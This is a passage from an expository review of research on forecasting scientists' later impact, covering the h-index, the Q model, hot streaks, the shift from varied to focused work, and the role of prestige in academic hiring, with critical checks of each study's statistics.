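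Two other studies avoid the overlap by predicting something other than citations. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* compared scientists' ranking by h-index with their ranking by scientific awards five years later. The average rank correlation fell from 0.32 for rankings made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that the scientist with the higher h-index also ranks higher on awards in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. A version of the h-index that divides credit among coauthors had a correlation of 0.33 in 2014. But awards often honour old work, so these figures may overstate how well the measures predict new work.

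The other study, *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research*, followed junior biomedical faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno. Those who later succeeded had started with an average h-index of 12.00, compared with 10.65 for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a useful difference. Based on the standard errors, the true gap could plausibly range from about two points in favour of the unsuccessful group to five in favour of the successful one.

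### Researchers who repeatedly write highly cited papers

More recent evidence suggests that researchers who write highly cited papers often write more of them. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) studied papers from 2022 to 2025 whose first or corresponding author worked in Ireland. It sorted the papers into about 330 subject categories and identified the most cited tenth in each category and year. Each Irish author received one point for a paper in the top tenth of every category its journal belongs to, and a fraction of a point for a paper in the top tenth of only some of them.

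The table groups researchers by their score in 2022 and shows what had happened to them by 2025. The last three columns cover only those who still published from an Irish institution in 2025.

| Score in 2022 | Researchers | Still publishing in Ireland in 2025 | Share with any score in 2025 | Median score in 2025 | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 29 | 25 | 68% | 1.00 | 0 to 4.00 |
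| Above 3, up to 4 | 33 | 28 | 61% | 0.50 | 0 to 1.99 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 110 | 95 | 67% | 1.00 | 0 to 3.90 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 388 | 308 | 52% | 0.25 | 0 to 2.00 |
| Exactly 1 | 1,999 | 929 | 32% | 0 | 0 to 1.00 |

Researchers who had scored in several years were also more likely to score again than those with a single good year. Among researchers still active in 2025, 36% of those who had scored in at least one year from 2022 to 2024 scored again in 2025, compared with 48% of those who had scored in at least two of those years and 66% of those who had scored in all three. These groups overlap, and their counts imply that only about 29% of those who had scored in exactly one year scored again.

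Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that a single highly cited paper has little predictive value, because researchers with one had a median score of zero in later years. The median alone doesn't establish this, because 32% of those still active did score in 2025, which could be well above the rate for researchers who had no such paper in 2022.

The scores also depend heavily on how many papers a researcher publishes. Because most journals belong to several categories, about a quarter of the papers earned at least part of a point. If every paper had the same 25% chance, someone with four eligible papers a year would score in 68% of years, about as often as the researchers who had scored three years running. Much of the persistence could therefore come from people who keep publishing a lot, even if their papers are no better than average.

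Exceptional years were also partly luck. Researchers who scored above 4 in 2022 had a median score of 5 that year, but those still active in 2025 had a median of 1 in that later year. Similarly, researchers who scored above 4 in 2025 had a median of 5 that year, but those who had been active in 2022 had a median of only about 2 then. Choosing people by their best year therefore exaggerates how good they usually are.

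*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* finds that prominent scientists in eight fields who led early in citations and h-index were still ahead after 10, 15 and 20 years. But these measures are cumulative, so an early lead remains part of the later total even if the person's new work is ordinary. The sample also leaves out people who started well but never became prominent.

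### Group averages and individual forecasts

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the limits of forecasting in many fields, describes h-index forecasts for early-career researchers as almost completely unreliable. This is compatible with the Irish results, because a weak correlation can produce clear differences between groups while barely narrowing the range of likely outcomes for one person.

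Suppose the impact of researchers' early work and later work has a correlation of 0.3, and both follow a log-normal distribution. Researchers in the top tenth early on would then have about a 21% chance of being in the top tenth later, roughly twice the 10% expected by chance. But they would also have a 29% chance of being in the bottom half.

If the logarithm of later impact has a standard deviation of 1, a researcher whose early record is unknown has a 95% chance of a later impact between about a seventh of the median researcher's and seven times the median. For a typical researcher in the top tenth by early record, the range is from about a quarter of the median to eleven times the median, which is higher but hardly narrower on the logarithmic scale.

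The time span matters too. The Irish study followed people for at most three years after the year used to group them, when many would still have had the same collaborators, grants and projects. A university making a permanent appointment needs a forecast over decades, and most of those things will change in that time. Penner and colleagues used five-year periods, which are closer to the span a university needs, and found a low correlation even among scientists who later became prominent.

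Early citations are more useful for choosing a large group of researchers than for choosing one. If early citations and later impact have a correlation of 0.3, a funder who backed 100 researchers from the top tenth by early citations could be confident that their average later impact would be well above that of 100 chosen at random. But if a laboratory had one post to fill, a candidate from that top tenth would have more later impact than a randomly chosen one only about 65% of the time.

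## How ability, output and luck combine in the Q model

Early citations are a weak guide to an individual researcher's later work, yet some researchers repeatedly write highly cited papers. The Q model accounts for both facts by treating a paper's impact as luck multiplied by a constant for its author, Q. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) developed the model in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using the records of 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They measured a paper's impact by its citations from those journals in its first ten years. Their main results come from the 2,887 physicists with long, steady careers described earlier, who make up 1.2% of the total.

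### When the best paper comes

Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. They also published many of their papers in those years, so the most cited one could fall there by chance. This makes the timing weaker evidence than it seems for the old idea that scientists do their best work when they are young or in mid-career.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Sinatra and colleagues randomly reassigned each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's own papers, keeping the number of papers published each year the same. This made no detectable difference to when the best paper appeared, whereas it would have changed the timing if physicists did better work at some ages.

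Under the random-impact rule, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence. Suppose a physicist writes 10 papers in the first decade of a career, 25 in the second and 5 in the third. Each paper has a 1 in 40 chance of being the most cited, so the most cited paper has a 62.5% chance of falling in the second decade and a 12.5% chance of falling in the third. The sample exaggerates the decline after 20 years because it includes some careers that ended soon after the 20-year minimum.

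Citations also did not rise in the papers leading up to the best one or stay higher afterwards. The papers just before and just after it had about the same average number of citations. The rule held in six other disciplines and for papers with a single author. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, report that it also holds for films, music and books. Their fit statistics for the rule are identical to those for a different test in the same paper, so one set is probably a copying error.

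Some groups depart from the rule. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 professors at US universities for five years before and after they received tenure, a permanent post. Each professor's most cited paper in that period tended to come before tenure, while comparison groups outside the tenure system followed the rule. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the pressure to win tenure brings out people's best work. Selection could produce the same pattern, because the sample includes only people who won tenure, and a highly cited early paper would have helped them win it.

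Selection probably explains a similar exception among Nobel laureates. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, reconstructed the careers of 545 laureates and found that their prizewinning papers came early in their sequence of publications. Nobel committees cannot choose someone they know has died, so a scientist who makes a discovery young has more time to be recognised for it. When Li and colleagues removed the prizewinning papers, each laureate's three most cited remaining papers followed the random-impact rule.

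The timing of software developers' biggest successes is also close to random. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who publish reusable software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They measured a project's impact by how many other packages depended on it. On average, the biggest success came 54.8% of the way through a developer's sequence of projects, compared with 56.2% if timing were random. The difference was larger in longer careers, perhaps because early projects had less competition, but it was small throughout.

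An older scientist's next paper is therefore about as likely to be their best as any earlier one was. Someone who now publishes less has fewer chances of a major success each year, but there is little evidence that each paper is less likely to be one.

### Why luck and output are not enough

The random-impact rule raises the possibility that researchers do not differ in impact at all. Sinatra and colleagues tested this with a luck-only model, in which every paper's impact comes from the same distribution and researchers differ only in how many papers they write. In this model, someone who publishes more is more likely to have a great success because they have more chances at one.

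This model reproduces the random timing of the best paper, but it can't explain the differences between physicists who publish equally often. Sinatra and colleagues compare three who each wrote about 100 papers. The most cited physicist's typical paper had 6.7 times as many citations as the least cited physicist's. Luck mostly averages out over 100 papers, so if nothing else separated two such physicists, their averages would differ by more than about 35% only one time in twenty. The three were chosen to illustrate the contrast, but even among thousands of physicists, luck would hardly ever produce a gap that large.

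The luck-only model also failed to match how the citations of a physicist's best paper rose with the number of papers they had written. In the real data, when a physicist's best paper was very highly cited, their other papers tended to be well cited too.

Simkin (2021) argues in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that part of that last comparison was wrong. Sinatra and colleagues plotted the citations of each physicist's best paper against the average for the physicist's other papers. They drew the luck-only curve by calculating the average of the other papers for each level of the best paper's citations, when they should have calculated the best paper's expected citations for each average. When Simkin repeated the comparison both ways on simulated careers, the Q model still fitted better after the correction, but by much less. The evidence against luck alone therefore rests mainly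 on the persistent differences between scientists with similar output.

### The formula for Q

The Q model adds one number for each scientist:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, Q is constant for each author, and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everybody. A very highly cited paper usually needs both a high Q and a high p. Any researcher can write a paper that hardly gets cited, because p can be low whatever their Q.

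Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c = log Q + log p. The luck in a scientist's papers tends to average out over a long career, so log Q is approximately the scientist's average log c minus the average log p. Sinatra and colleagues estimate the average log p at 0.92, using natural logarithms.

The formula is meant for long records, but five papers can illustrate it. Suppose a physicist's papers have 4, 8, 10, 25 and 100 citations. The average of their logarithms is 2.72, which gives a Q of about 6.0. If the top paper had 1,000 citations instead of 100, the citation total would be seven times as high, but Q would rise only to 9.6. A high Q therefore requires many well-cited papers rather than a single huge success.

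Across the physicists, log Q had a variance of 0.21 and log p, the luck term, had a variance of 0.93. A physicist at the 90th percentile of Q therefore receives 3.2 times as many citations as one at the 10th percentile for an equally lucky paper. But an author's paper at the 90th percentile of luck receives 12 times as many citations as the same author's paper at the 10th percentile.

In the fitted model, luck had no relationship with either Q or output, but scientists with a higher Q tended to publish more. Sinatra and colleagues call this link slight, though their figures imply a correlation of 0.34, which is higher than that of some predictors people use to select candidates.

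They also argue that publishing more does little for a scientist with a low Q. If Q is 1.2, the most cited of 100 papers should get about 30 citations, and doubling output adds only seven. If Q is 10, the most cited should get about 250, and doubling output adds more than 50. But because Q multiplies every paper's citations, the proportional gain is about the same for both scientists, a little over 20%, and writing more papers cannot close the gap between them.

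### How many papers it takes to estimate Q

Differences in Q between researchers account for about 18% of the variance in the log impact of a single paper (0.21 out of 1.14), and luck accounts for the other 82%.

Averaging over several papers reduces the luck. With n papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/n, so the share of the differences in scientists' averages that comes from Q is:

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

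Psychologists call this share the reliability of a measure. The table gives reliabilities calculated from the published variances. The last column converts each one into the chance that a scientist with an above-median average also has an above-median Q, which would be 50% if the average contained no information about Q.

| Papers averaged | Reliability | Chance that an above-median average goes with an above-median Q |
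|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 86% |

Most people applying for their first research post have only a few papers. With five papers each, luck would account for nearly half of the variation between applicants' averages, even if the model were exactly right.

Sinatra and colleagues state that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. This figure doesn't measure reliability, which compares the error with the real differences between scientists. The figure also seems to depend on a particular definition of error, because the fitted variances imply that an estimate of Q from 20 papers would typically be off by more than a fifth.

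Estimating Q from a scientist's early papers also involves a long wait. The formula uses the citations each paper receives over ten years, so a scientist who writes 20 papers in eight years cannot have a Q based on all of them until year 18. A committee could count citations over a shorter period, but the counts would be noisier, and the reliabilities in the table would no longer apply.

Williams, in *Predicting Scientific Success*, reports that Staša Milojević, an information scientist not involved in the research, found it encouraging that a scientist's best paper can come at any time. But Milojević also pointed out that someone with a low Q early on is unlikely ever to have a big impact. That follows if Q is known, but a low estimate from a few papers is weaker evidence. After five papers, about a quarter of scientists with a below-median average would have an above-median Q.

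The 18% also depends on the data and on how the model is fitted. Janosov and colleagues obtained much lower shares for luck, 52% in theoretical computer science and 55% in political science. If those figures were right, Q would explain nearly half the variance in a single paper's impact, and five papers would be about as informative as 20 are in the table.

These lower estimates of luck's share may be unreliable. They were almost the same for hip-hop, film production and astronomy, between 51% and 56%, which may reflect the fitting procedure more than the fields. The values given for psychology imply 73%. When the model was fitted to another 20,296 scientists from many disciplines, luck accounted for around 80% of the variance, close to the original result. The original variances are therefore the better guide, although they may not hold in every field. In the data on the 20,296 scientists,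 estimates of Q needed about 15 to 17 papers to reach the reliability usually expected for important decisions about individuals.

### Tests of the model

If Q is constant, the first and second halves of a career should give similar estimates of Q. Sinatra and colleagues checked this for 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the difference between the two estimates was within the range produced by shuffling their papers.

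This is good evidence that large changes in Q are uncommon, but it does not establish that each person's Q is constant. With 25 papers in each half, a physicist's Q could rise by 50% and the change would still look like chance. In a separate check that followed Q through individual careers, about a quarter of the physicists had a Q that varied somewhat more than the model predicted.

Penner and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, also suggest that Q is only approximately constant. If scientists publish ten papers in each of two periods, the Q model implies a correlation of 0.69 between their average log impact in the first period and in the second. Penner and colleagues found only a low correlation between five-year periods, even among prominent physicists. They counted citations over a shorter time, which would weaken the correlation, but changes in Q could weaken it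 too. A later model, in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), allows a scientist's impact to rise for a limited period and still reproduces the Q model's predictions about differences between scientists.

Sinatra and colleagues also used Q to forecast the h-index. For physicists with at least 100 papers, they estimated Q from the first 20 and predicted the h-index after 40 papers. The actual value was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the physicists. When they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index after 70, the figure was 81%.

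A well-calibrated forecast would fall within two standard deviations about 95% of the time. The model therefore missed nearly six times as often as it should have with 20 papers, and about four times as often with 50. Its predictions may still be useful on average, but its stated uncertainty is too small.

The test was also easier than a real hiring decision. The h-index after 40 papers counts the first 20, so some of the agreement is automatic. The ten-year citation counts used to estimate Q include citations that a hiring committee would not yet have seen. The model also forecasts the h-index after a given number of papers, so it doesn't predict how long the scientist will take to write them or whether they will stay in research.

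Sinatra and colleagues tested Q against Nobel prizes, an outcome that isn't measured in citations. They ranked the physicists by Q, total citations, h-index, number of papers and citations to the best paper. Ranking by Q was the best at placing laureates near the top, and ranking by number of papers was the worst.

The quality of this ranking depends on how it is measured. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) estimates from the published graphs that the sample contained about 25 laureates. Five of them were among the top 25 physicists by Q, and a list ranked by Q that was long enough to include all the laureates would also include about 734 others. Simkin calculates a correlation of 0.19 between being in the top 25 and winning the prize, and concludes that Q is not a good predictor.

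But a random group of 25 physicists would include only about 0.2 laureates on average, so the top 25 by Q contained over 20 times as many as expected. Q is useful for drawing up a long list of possible laureates but poor at identifying which of them will win, partly because at most three people can share the prize each year and many excellent physicists never receive one.

The main ranking used whole careers, so it was not a forecast. Sinatra and colleagues report that Q estimated early in a career also identified laureates better than the other measures did. But prizewinning papers tend to come early and would raise the early estimates. Li and colleagues checked for this problem in a separate comparison. In their first five years of publishing, future laureates produced papers in the most cited 1% at more than six times the rate of other scientists in their fields. A substantial gap remained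 after Li and colleagues left out laureates who had already published their prizewinning work. The comparison shows that future laureates usually start well, but it doesn't measure how many of the scientists who start equally well go on to win.

### Whether Q measures ability

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to use available knowledge in a way that raises a paper's impact. They say they do not know how far Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the field, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra described Q as a measure of how the scientific community perceives someone's output and said, "This is not a measure of the quality of a scientist."

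In *The Q-Factor*, a chapter of their 2021 book, Wang and Barabási introduce Q to correct a model that leaves out ability and talent. They write that Q seems "sufficient to explain what differentiates one scientist from another". But Q is calculated from the citations it is supposed to explain, so a scientist whose papers are consistently well cited will have a high Q whatever the reason.

Two of the possible reasons are when someone publishes and in what field. The main analysis did not adjust citations for a paper's year or subfield, though Sinatra and colleagues report that doing so did not change their conclusions. Adjusting might leave the general pattern intact but change the Q of particular people.

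Janosov and colleagues estimate a Q of 1,719 for Christopher Nolan and only 4.8 for Michael Curtiz, and treat *Casablanca* as the lucky exception in Curtiz's career. They measure a film's impact by how many people have rated it on the Internet Movie Database. Curtiz died in 1962, long before the site existed, and its users are much more likely to rate recent films. Much of the gap in Q may therefore reflect the directors' eras rather than their ability.

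Simkin argues in the 2020 paper that a high Q is closer to marketing ability than to an ability to do better work. The number of ratings correlated at only 0.02 with the average rating for books, and at 0.15 with critics' scores for films. These figures do not transfer easily to physics. Readers choose books they expect to like, so a little-known book may be rated mainly by its admirers, whereas physicists often have to cite work because their own depends on it. But the argument shows that a person's work can be consistently popular without being consistently better.

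Reputation could even produce differences between authors who start out identical. Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and no differences in talent. They mostly copy citations from one another's recent papers, and are more likely to copy citations to authors who are already highly cited. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If every paper had an equal chance of making the top 25, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

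The simulation does not reproduce a whole career, though, because all the papers appear at the start. If scientists' reputations kept growing over decades of publishing, their later papers should be cited more than their early ones. The random-impact rule is evidence against a strong effect of this kind. An advantage that someone gains early and keeps, such as a post at a famous university, would be harder to distinguish from ability.

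Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting differences between developers from temporary ones by comparing projects at different distances apart in a developer's career. Consecutive projects were more similar in impact than projects far apart, which a constant Q alone would not explain. This suggests that success also brings a temporary advantage. Lasting differences explained about 25% of the variance in a project's impact, close to the 18% for physicists' papers.

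They estimate that this constant part accounts for only a fifth of the persistence in impact, but the estimate rose to between 35% and 100% when they excluded years in which they had to fill in missing data. They also calculate it by extending their curve to a distance of zero, which implies an impossible correlation of about 1.3. The constant part is probably more important than their estimate of a fifth suggests.

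Even so, Ibrahim and Zaki call it positional advantage rather than skill, because a developer's visibility and place in the network of projects also affect who uses their code. They detected no change in its importance after the release of ChatGPT, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

A high Q that comes from skill at choosing problems should survive a change of employer or field, but a researcher whose high Q comes from a well-known laboratory or a fashionable subject may lose much of it by moving.

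## Hot streaks in scientific careers

If a scientist's Q never changed, their most cited papers would fall at random points in their career. Lu Liu and colleagues tested whether the timing is random in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (*Nature*, 2018). They studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists who had at least 15 papers and 20 years of publishing. They measured impact by a paper's citations in its first ten years, an artwork's auction price and a film's rating on the Internet Movie Database.

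In line with the random-impact rule, a person's best, second-best and third-best works could each come at any point in their sequence of works. But these works tended to come close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. The clustering disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's works.

The clustering of a scientist's best papers is real but modest. If a scientist has 50 papers, the top two would be adjacent 4% of the time in a random order, and 1.57 times that rate is about 6%. Long runs of good work differed more from chance. Scientists were about 20 times as likely to publish 20 papers in a row above their own median as they would be in shuffled careers, though such runs were rare.

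### A temporary rise in impact

To explain the clustering, Liu and colleagues proposed a model in which a person's usual level of impact rises for a limited time and then returns to where it was:

- Γ(t) = Γ_H during the hot streak
- Γ(t) = Γ₀ at all other times

For scientists, Γ(t) is the average logarithm of a paper's citations at time t, and individual papers vary around it with standard deviation σ. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set Γ₀ at 3, Γ_H at 4 and σ at 1.3, and gave each scientist one four-year streak. With natural logarithms, a typical paper gets about 20 citations outside the streak and 55 during it. The simulated careers had the same kind of clustering as the real ones.

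Even in this model, luck matters more than the streak. A paper from the streak would get more citations than one from outside it only about 71% of the time. If a fifth of a scientist's papers fell within the streak, the streak would account for about 9% of the variance in log citations across all of that scientist's papers.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to real careers, allowing up to three streaks in each.

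| | Scientists | Artists | Film directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one streak | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Share of these with only one | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Most common length | 3.7 years | 5.7 years | 5.2 years |
| Median length | 4.8 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |

The median is higher than the most common length because some streaks last much longer than most. Among scientists, the average length ranged from about three years in chemistry to 7.5 in geophysics.

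During a streak, scientists published only as many papers as expected in a period starting at a random point in their careers. Those whose work usually had more impact also reached a higher level of impact during their streaks. After a streak, the average scientist's impact returned to its earlier level.

The model explains how a scientist's best papers can cluster even though each can come at any point in a career. With the simulation's settings, the most cited of 50 papers would fall within a ten-paper streak a little over half the time. If one scientist's streak covers papers 6 to 15 and another's covers papers 31 to 40, each will probably have several of their best papers close together. But because streaks start at random, the best papers of a large group of scientists will be spread across the whole sequence of papers.

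### Forecasts before and during a streak

A temporary rise in a researcher's impact can mislead anyone who assumes it will continue. Suppose a scientist publishes the same number of papers every year, and the papers average 20 citations each, except during one four-year streak, when they average 54. The table compares forecasts made at three points in this career with the actual average over the following ten years.

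| When the forecast is made | Papers used | Forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the streak | The previous ten years | 20 | 34 |
| Halfway through the streak | Those from the streak so far | 54 | 27 |
| Just after the streak | The previous ten years | 34 | 20 |

The forecast made halfway through the streak is twice as high as it should be. A longer record would reduce the error, but a young researcher may have published nothing before the streak began, and a committee then couldn't tell a temporary rise from a high usual level.

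Ten-year citation counts would come too late to help, because even the count for the first paper of a four-year streak would be complete only six years after the streak ended. The existence of streaks is a reason to expect very strong recent work to be followed by work closer to the researcher's usual level, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Liu and colleagues found that their model described the growth of scientists' total citations better than a model with constant impact, especially for those with early streaks. But a forecaster would not know when a future streak would start.

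### How many scientists have a streak

The evidence that good papers cluster is stronger than the evidence that 90% of scientists have a hot streak. Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, found similar clustering among 100,000 scientists with at least 30 papers and careers of over 20 years. But they argue that the method Liu and colleagues used to find individual streaks can mistake one great paper for a run of good ones.

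The method fits the model to a moving average of impact rather than to each paper's impact. Each average covers a tenth of the scientist's papers, or five papers if that is more. Suppose a scientist has 40 papers, one with 400 citations and the rest with 20 each. The exceptional paper is included in five successive averages and raises each of them by 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, so the smoothed record looks as if five papers in a row had about 36 citations each. This rise would meet both of Liu and colleagues' conditions for a streak, which are that it lasts for at least five works and exceeds the usual level by more than the standard deviation of the smoothed record.

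When Higashide and colleagues averaged over more papers, the fitted streaks became longer, and their most common length matched the number of papers averaged. The estimate that streaks last about four years may therefore partly reflect the choice to average over a tenth of a scientist's papers. When the researchers fitted the model to unsmoothed records, only about 30% of scientists had a streak.

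The 30% figure is not a reliable replacement for the 90% figure. Higashide and colleagues say the second analysis was not a complete replication, and they report its sample size inconsistently, as 500 scientists in one passage and 100,000 in another. Fitting the model without smoothing could also miss real streaks, because individual papers vary so much.

Higashide and colleagues prefer a simpler definition, in which a streak is five consecutive papers, at least three of which are among the scientist's own most cited 10%. About 35% of their sample had one. But if papers came in random order, about 12% of scientists with 50 papers would have at least one streak by chance, as would more than a quarter of those with 100. The share of scientists whose streaks reflect a real change in their work is therefore still uncertain.

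The two studies also differ on timing. Higashide and colleagues found that single successes were spread evenly over careers, but streaks of successes were more common near the beginning and the end. Early streaks often involved repeated work with the same co-authors, and late streaks often involved large teams. Only 21 of the 45 fields with enough streaks to analyse had both peaks.

The early peak may partly reflect survivorship bias, since an early run of well-cited papers could help people stay in research for the 20 years the sample required. Large projects may contribute to the later peak, because they often publish several papers at once. A scientist named on all of those papers could appear to have a streak without any change in their own work.

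### Varied work followed by focus

If hot streaks started entirely at random, a researcher's work could not help predict them. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked for changes in what people worked on around the start of a streak.

To identify a scientist's topics, they linked any two of the scientist's papers that cited at least one work in common, with stronger links for papers that shared more references. An algorithm then sorted the papers into closely linked groups, and each group counted as a topic. They measured how varied a set of papers was by its entropy:

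H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of the papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers. H is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. Six papers divided equally among three topics have an H of 0.61, while five on one topic and one on another have an H of 0.25.

John Fenn, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in chemistry, is one of their examples. His H fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, the work that won him the prize. Across the 20,040 scientists, papers were more varied before a streak, and more focused during it, than around a randomly chosen date. After the streak, variety returned to normal.

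Liu and colleagues then divided each career into varied periods, when the person's work was more varied than their own average, and focused periods, when it was less varied. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when a focused period followed a varied one. It was less likely than usual to begin after a varied period that did not lead to focus, or with a focused period that did not follow a varied one. Artists and film directors had the same pattern.

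The 19.2% is a relative increase from a low base. According to the supplement to Liu and colleagues' preprint, the chance that a scientist's streak began at the start of any given spell was 7.3%. The increase raises that to 8.7% for shifts from variety to focus, so more than nine in ten of those shifts did not coincide with the start of a streak. Even if the shift caused the whole increase, it would produce only one extra streak for about every 70 shifts. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. They dated the streaks with the moving-average method, and errors in those dates may have made the association look weaker than it is.

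Other research also suggests that varied work lowers impact unless it leads to a productive line of research. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which covers millions of papers and patents, found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (2023), a study of six disciplines, links extensive exploration to lower impact.

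However, how far researchers move between topics seems to matter. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reports that physicists who often switched between nearby topics later wrote better-cited papers, and finds the same in chemistry and biomedicine. These results are compatible with the 2021 study because exploration can lower the impact of the papers written during it and still lead to a topic that produces well-cited work later.

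### Strategy, a good topic or shared citations

One interpretation is that exploring several topics and then concentrating on one causes the streak. Exploring raises the chance of finding a good idea, and concentrating gives the researcher time to develop it. If so, a funder could help by giving researchers freedom to explore and then enough support to stay with one topic.

Another possibility is that focus is mainly a sign that someone has already found a good topic. A chemist might try four methods, find that one works unusually well, and spend the next four years on it, writing papers that are widely cited. Another might try four, find nothing promising and keep looking. Comparing the two would link focus to success, but telling the second chemist to choose a method and stick to it would not help her.

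Some of the evidence fits this second account. In about 80% of cases, scientists concentrated on a topic they had worked on before. That topic was less likely than expected to be their most recent, most frequent or most cited one, so they were not simply following citations to their earlier papers. They may have been responding to something the database does not record, such as a promising lab result.

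Liu and colleagues tested six other explanations and found that none alone could account for the streaks. Scientists did not receive more new grants than usual around the start of a streak or work with more eminent co-authors during it, and they were less likely than expected to change institutions. But the study is correlational, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and these tests do not establish that the shift to focus causes streaks.

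None of the six tests examined whether a famous paper brings citations to its author's related papers. People who read the famous paper may also find and cite the author's other papers on the subject. This could explain both the clustering and the focus, because it would produce a group of highly cited papers on one topic, published close together, even if the other papers would have attracted little attention by themselves.

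One of the six tests comes close. If a streak consisted of a breakthrough and weaker papers that followed from it, the most cited paper should usually come before the second most cited, but the two orders were equally common. This is evidence against that simple version, although readers of a famous paper may also cite the earlier work that led to it.

Evidence from economics offers some support for the idea that the work itself changes during a hot streak. According to the blog post *Is your hot streak also your most disruptive streak?* (2026), Chen, Bornmann and Bu studied 21,271 economists and found that papers from hot streaks were more disruptive than the same economists' other papers. A disruptive paper is one that later researchers tend to cite without also citing the work it built on. Routine follow-up papers should not be especially disruptive, but a few very original papers could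 raise the average for a whole streak.

A hot streak may also reflect the project as much as the person. *Team careers in science* (2024) finds that the most cited papers of long-lasting research teams also cluster in time. A team that finds a productive method may publish a series of well-cited papers, and each member will then appear to have a personal streak.

Researchers could test more directly whether citations to one of a scientist's papers lead to citations of the others by excluding any citing paper that refers to more than one of them. If most of the clustering disappeared, the likely cause would be readers citing related papers together. If it remained, a real rise in the work's impact would be more plausible.

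## Where researchers trained and where they work

Employers who know little about a candidate's work often judge by where the person studied or works now. In North America, a small share of universities trains most professors. In 2015, Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore traced where about 19,000 professors of computer science, business and history had earned their doctorates. Inside Higher Ed reports that a quarter of the institutions had trained 71% to 86% of these professors, depending on the discipline. In computer science, 18 universities had trained half of all professors, according to a Slate article that Clauset (2015) co-wrote.

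Wapman and colleagues later found similar concentration in every part of US academia. Of professors with US doctorates, 80% trained at 20.4% of the universities, and almost one in seven trained at one of five universities. The researchers measured a department's prestige by whether other prestigious departments hire its graduates. In mathematics and computing, only 13% of professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they trained.

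### Small differences and a high bar

Some of this concentration arises because large programmes send more people onto the job market. The rest could arise because famous programmes produce better researchers or because hiring committees favour famous names.

Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore argued that merit alone could not explain the gaps in hiring. If it did, professors from the top ten departments would have to be two to six times as productive as those from departments ranked 21st to 30th, which they considered implausible. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues replied that small differences between graduates can produce large gaps when very few applicants get jobs (*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*, 2017).

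Suppose the quality of graduates follows a bell curve at two programmes, and the average at the stronger one is half a standard deviation higher. If employers hire everyone above the weaker programme's average, 69% of graduates from the stronger programme get jobs, compared with 50% from the weaker one. If employers hire only people at least two standard deviations above the weaker programme's average, the figures are 6.7% and 2.3%. Graduates of the stronger programme are then nearly three times as likely to be hired, although their quality is the same in both cases.

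Miuccio and colleagues illustrated this with 1,871 psychology students. They scored each student by adding up the impact factors of the journals the student had published in (a journal's impact factor is roughly its average number of citations per recent paper). Students at the top ten universities averaged 11.7, and students at lower-ranked universities averaged 5.7. In their model, if departments hired the top 5% by score, students from the top ten universities would have a 15% chance of a job and the others a 1.9% chance, an eightfold gap.

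That gap is probably too large. The model assumes that scores follow an exponential curve, which fits badly because more than half of the students scored zero. When Miuccio and colleagues left out those students and dropped the exponential assumption, the chances were 8.2% and 3.3%, so one was about two and a half times the other. It is also odd to call the two groups similar when one had twice the average score of the other. But the general argument is sound, so concentrated hiring is compatible with both fair selection and favouritism.

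There is more direct evidence that committees reward things other than research. *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) compared tenured professors who earned doctorates in the same field at the same university. Those whose parents had no college degree worked at institutions ranked about 11% lower than did those who had a parent with a graduate degree other than a PhD. Differences in the quantity and quality of their research explained at most two-fifths of the gap. An employer who judges candidates' past work by their current university will therefore underrate some of them.

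### Pairs of computer scientists

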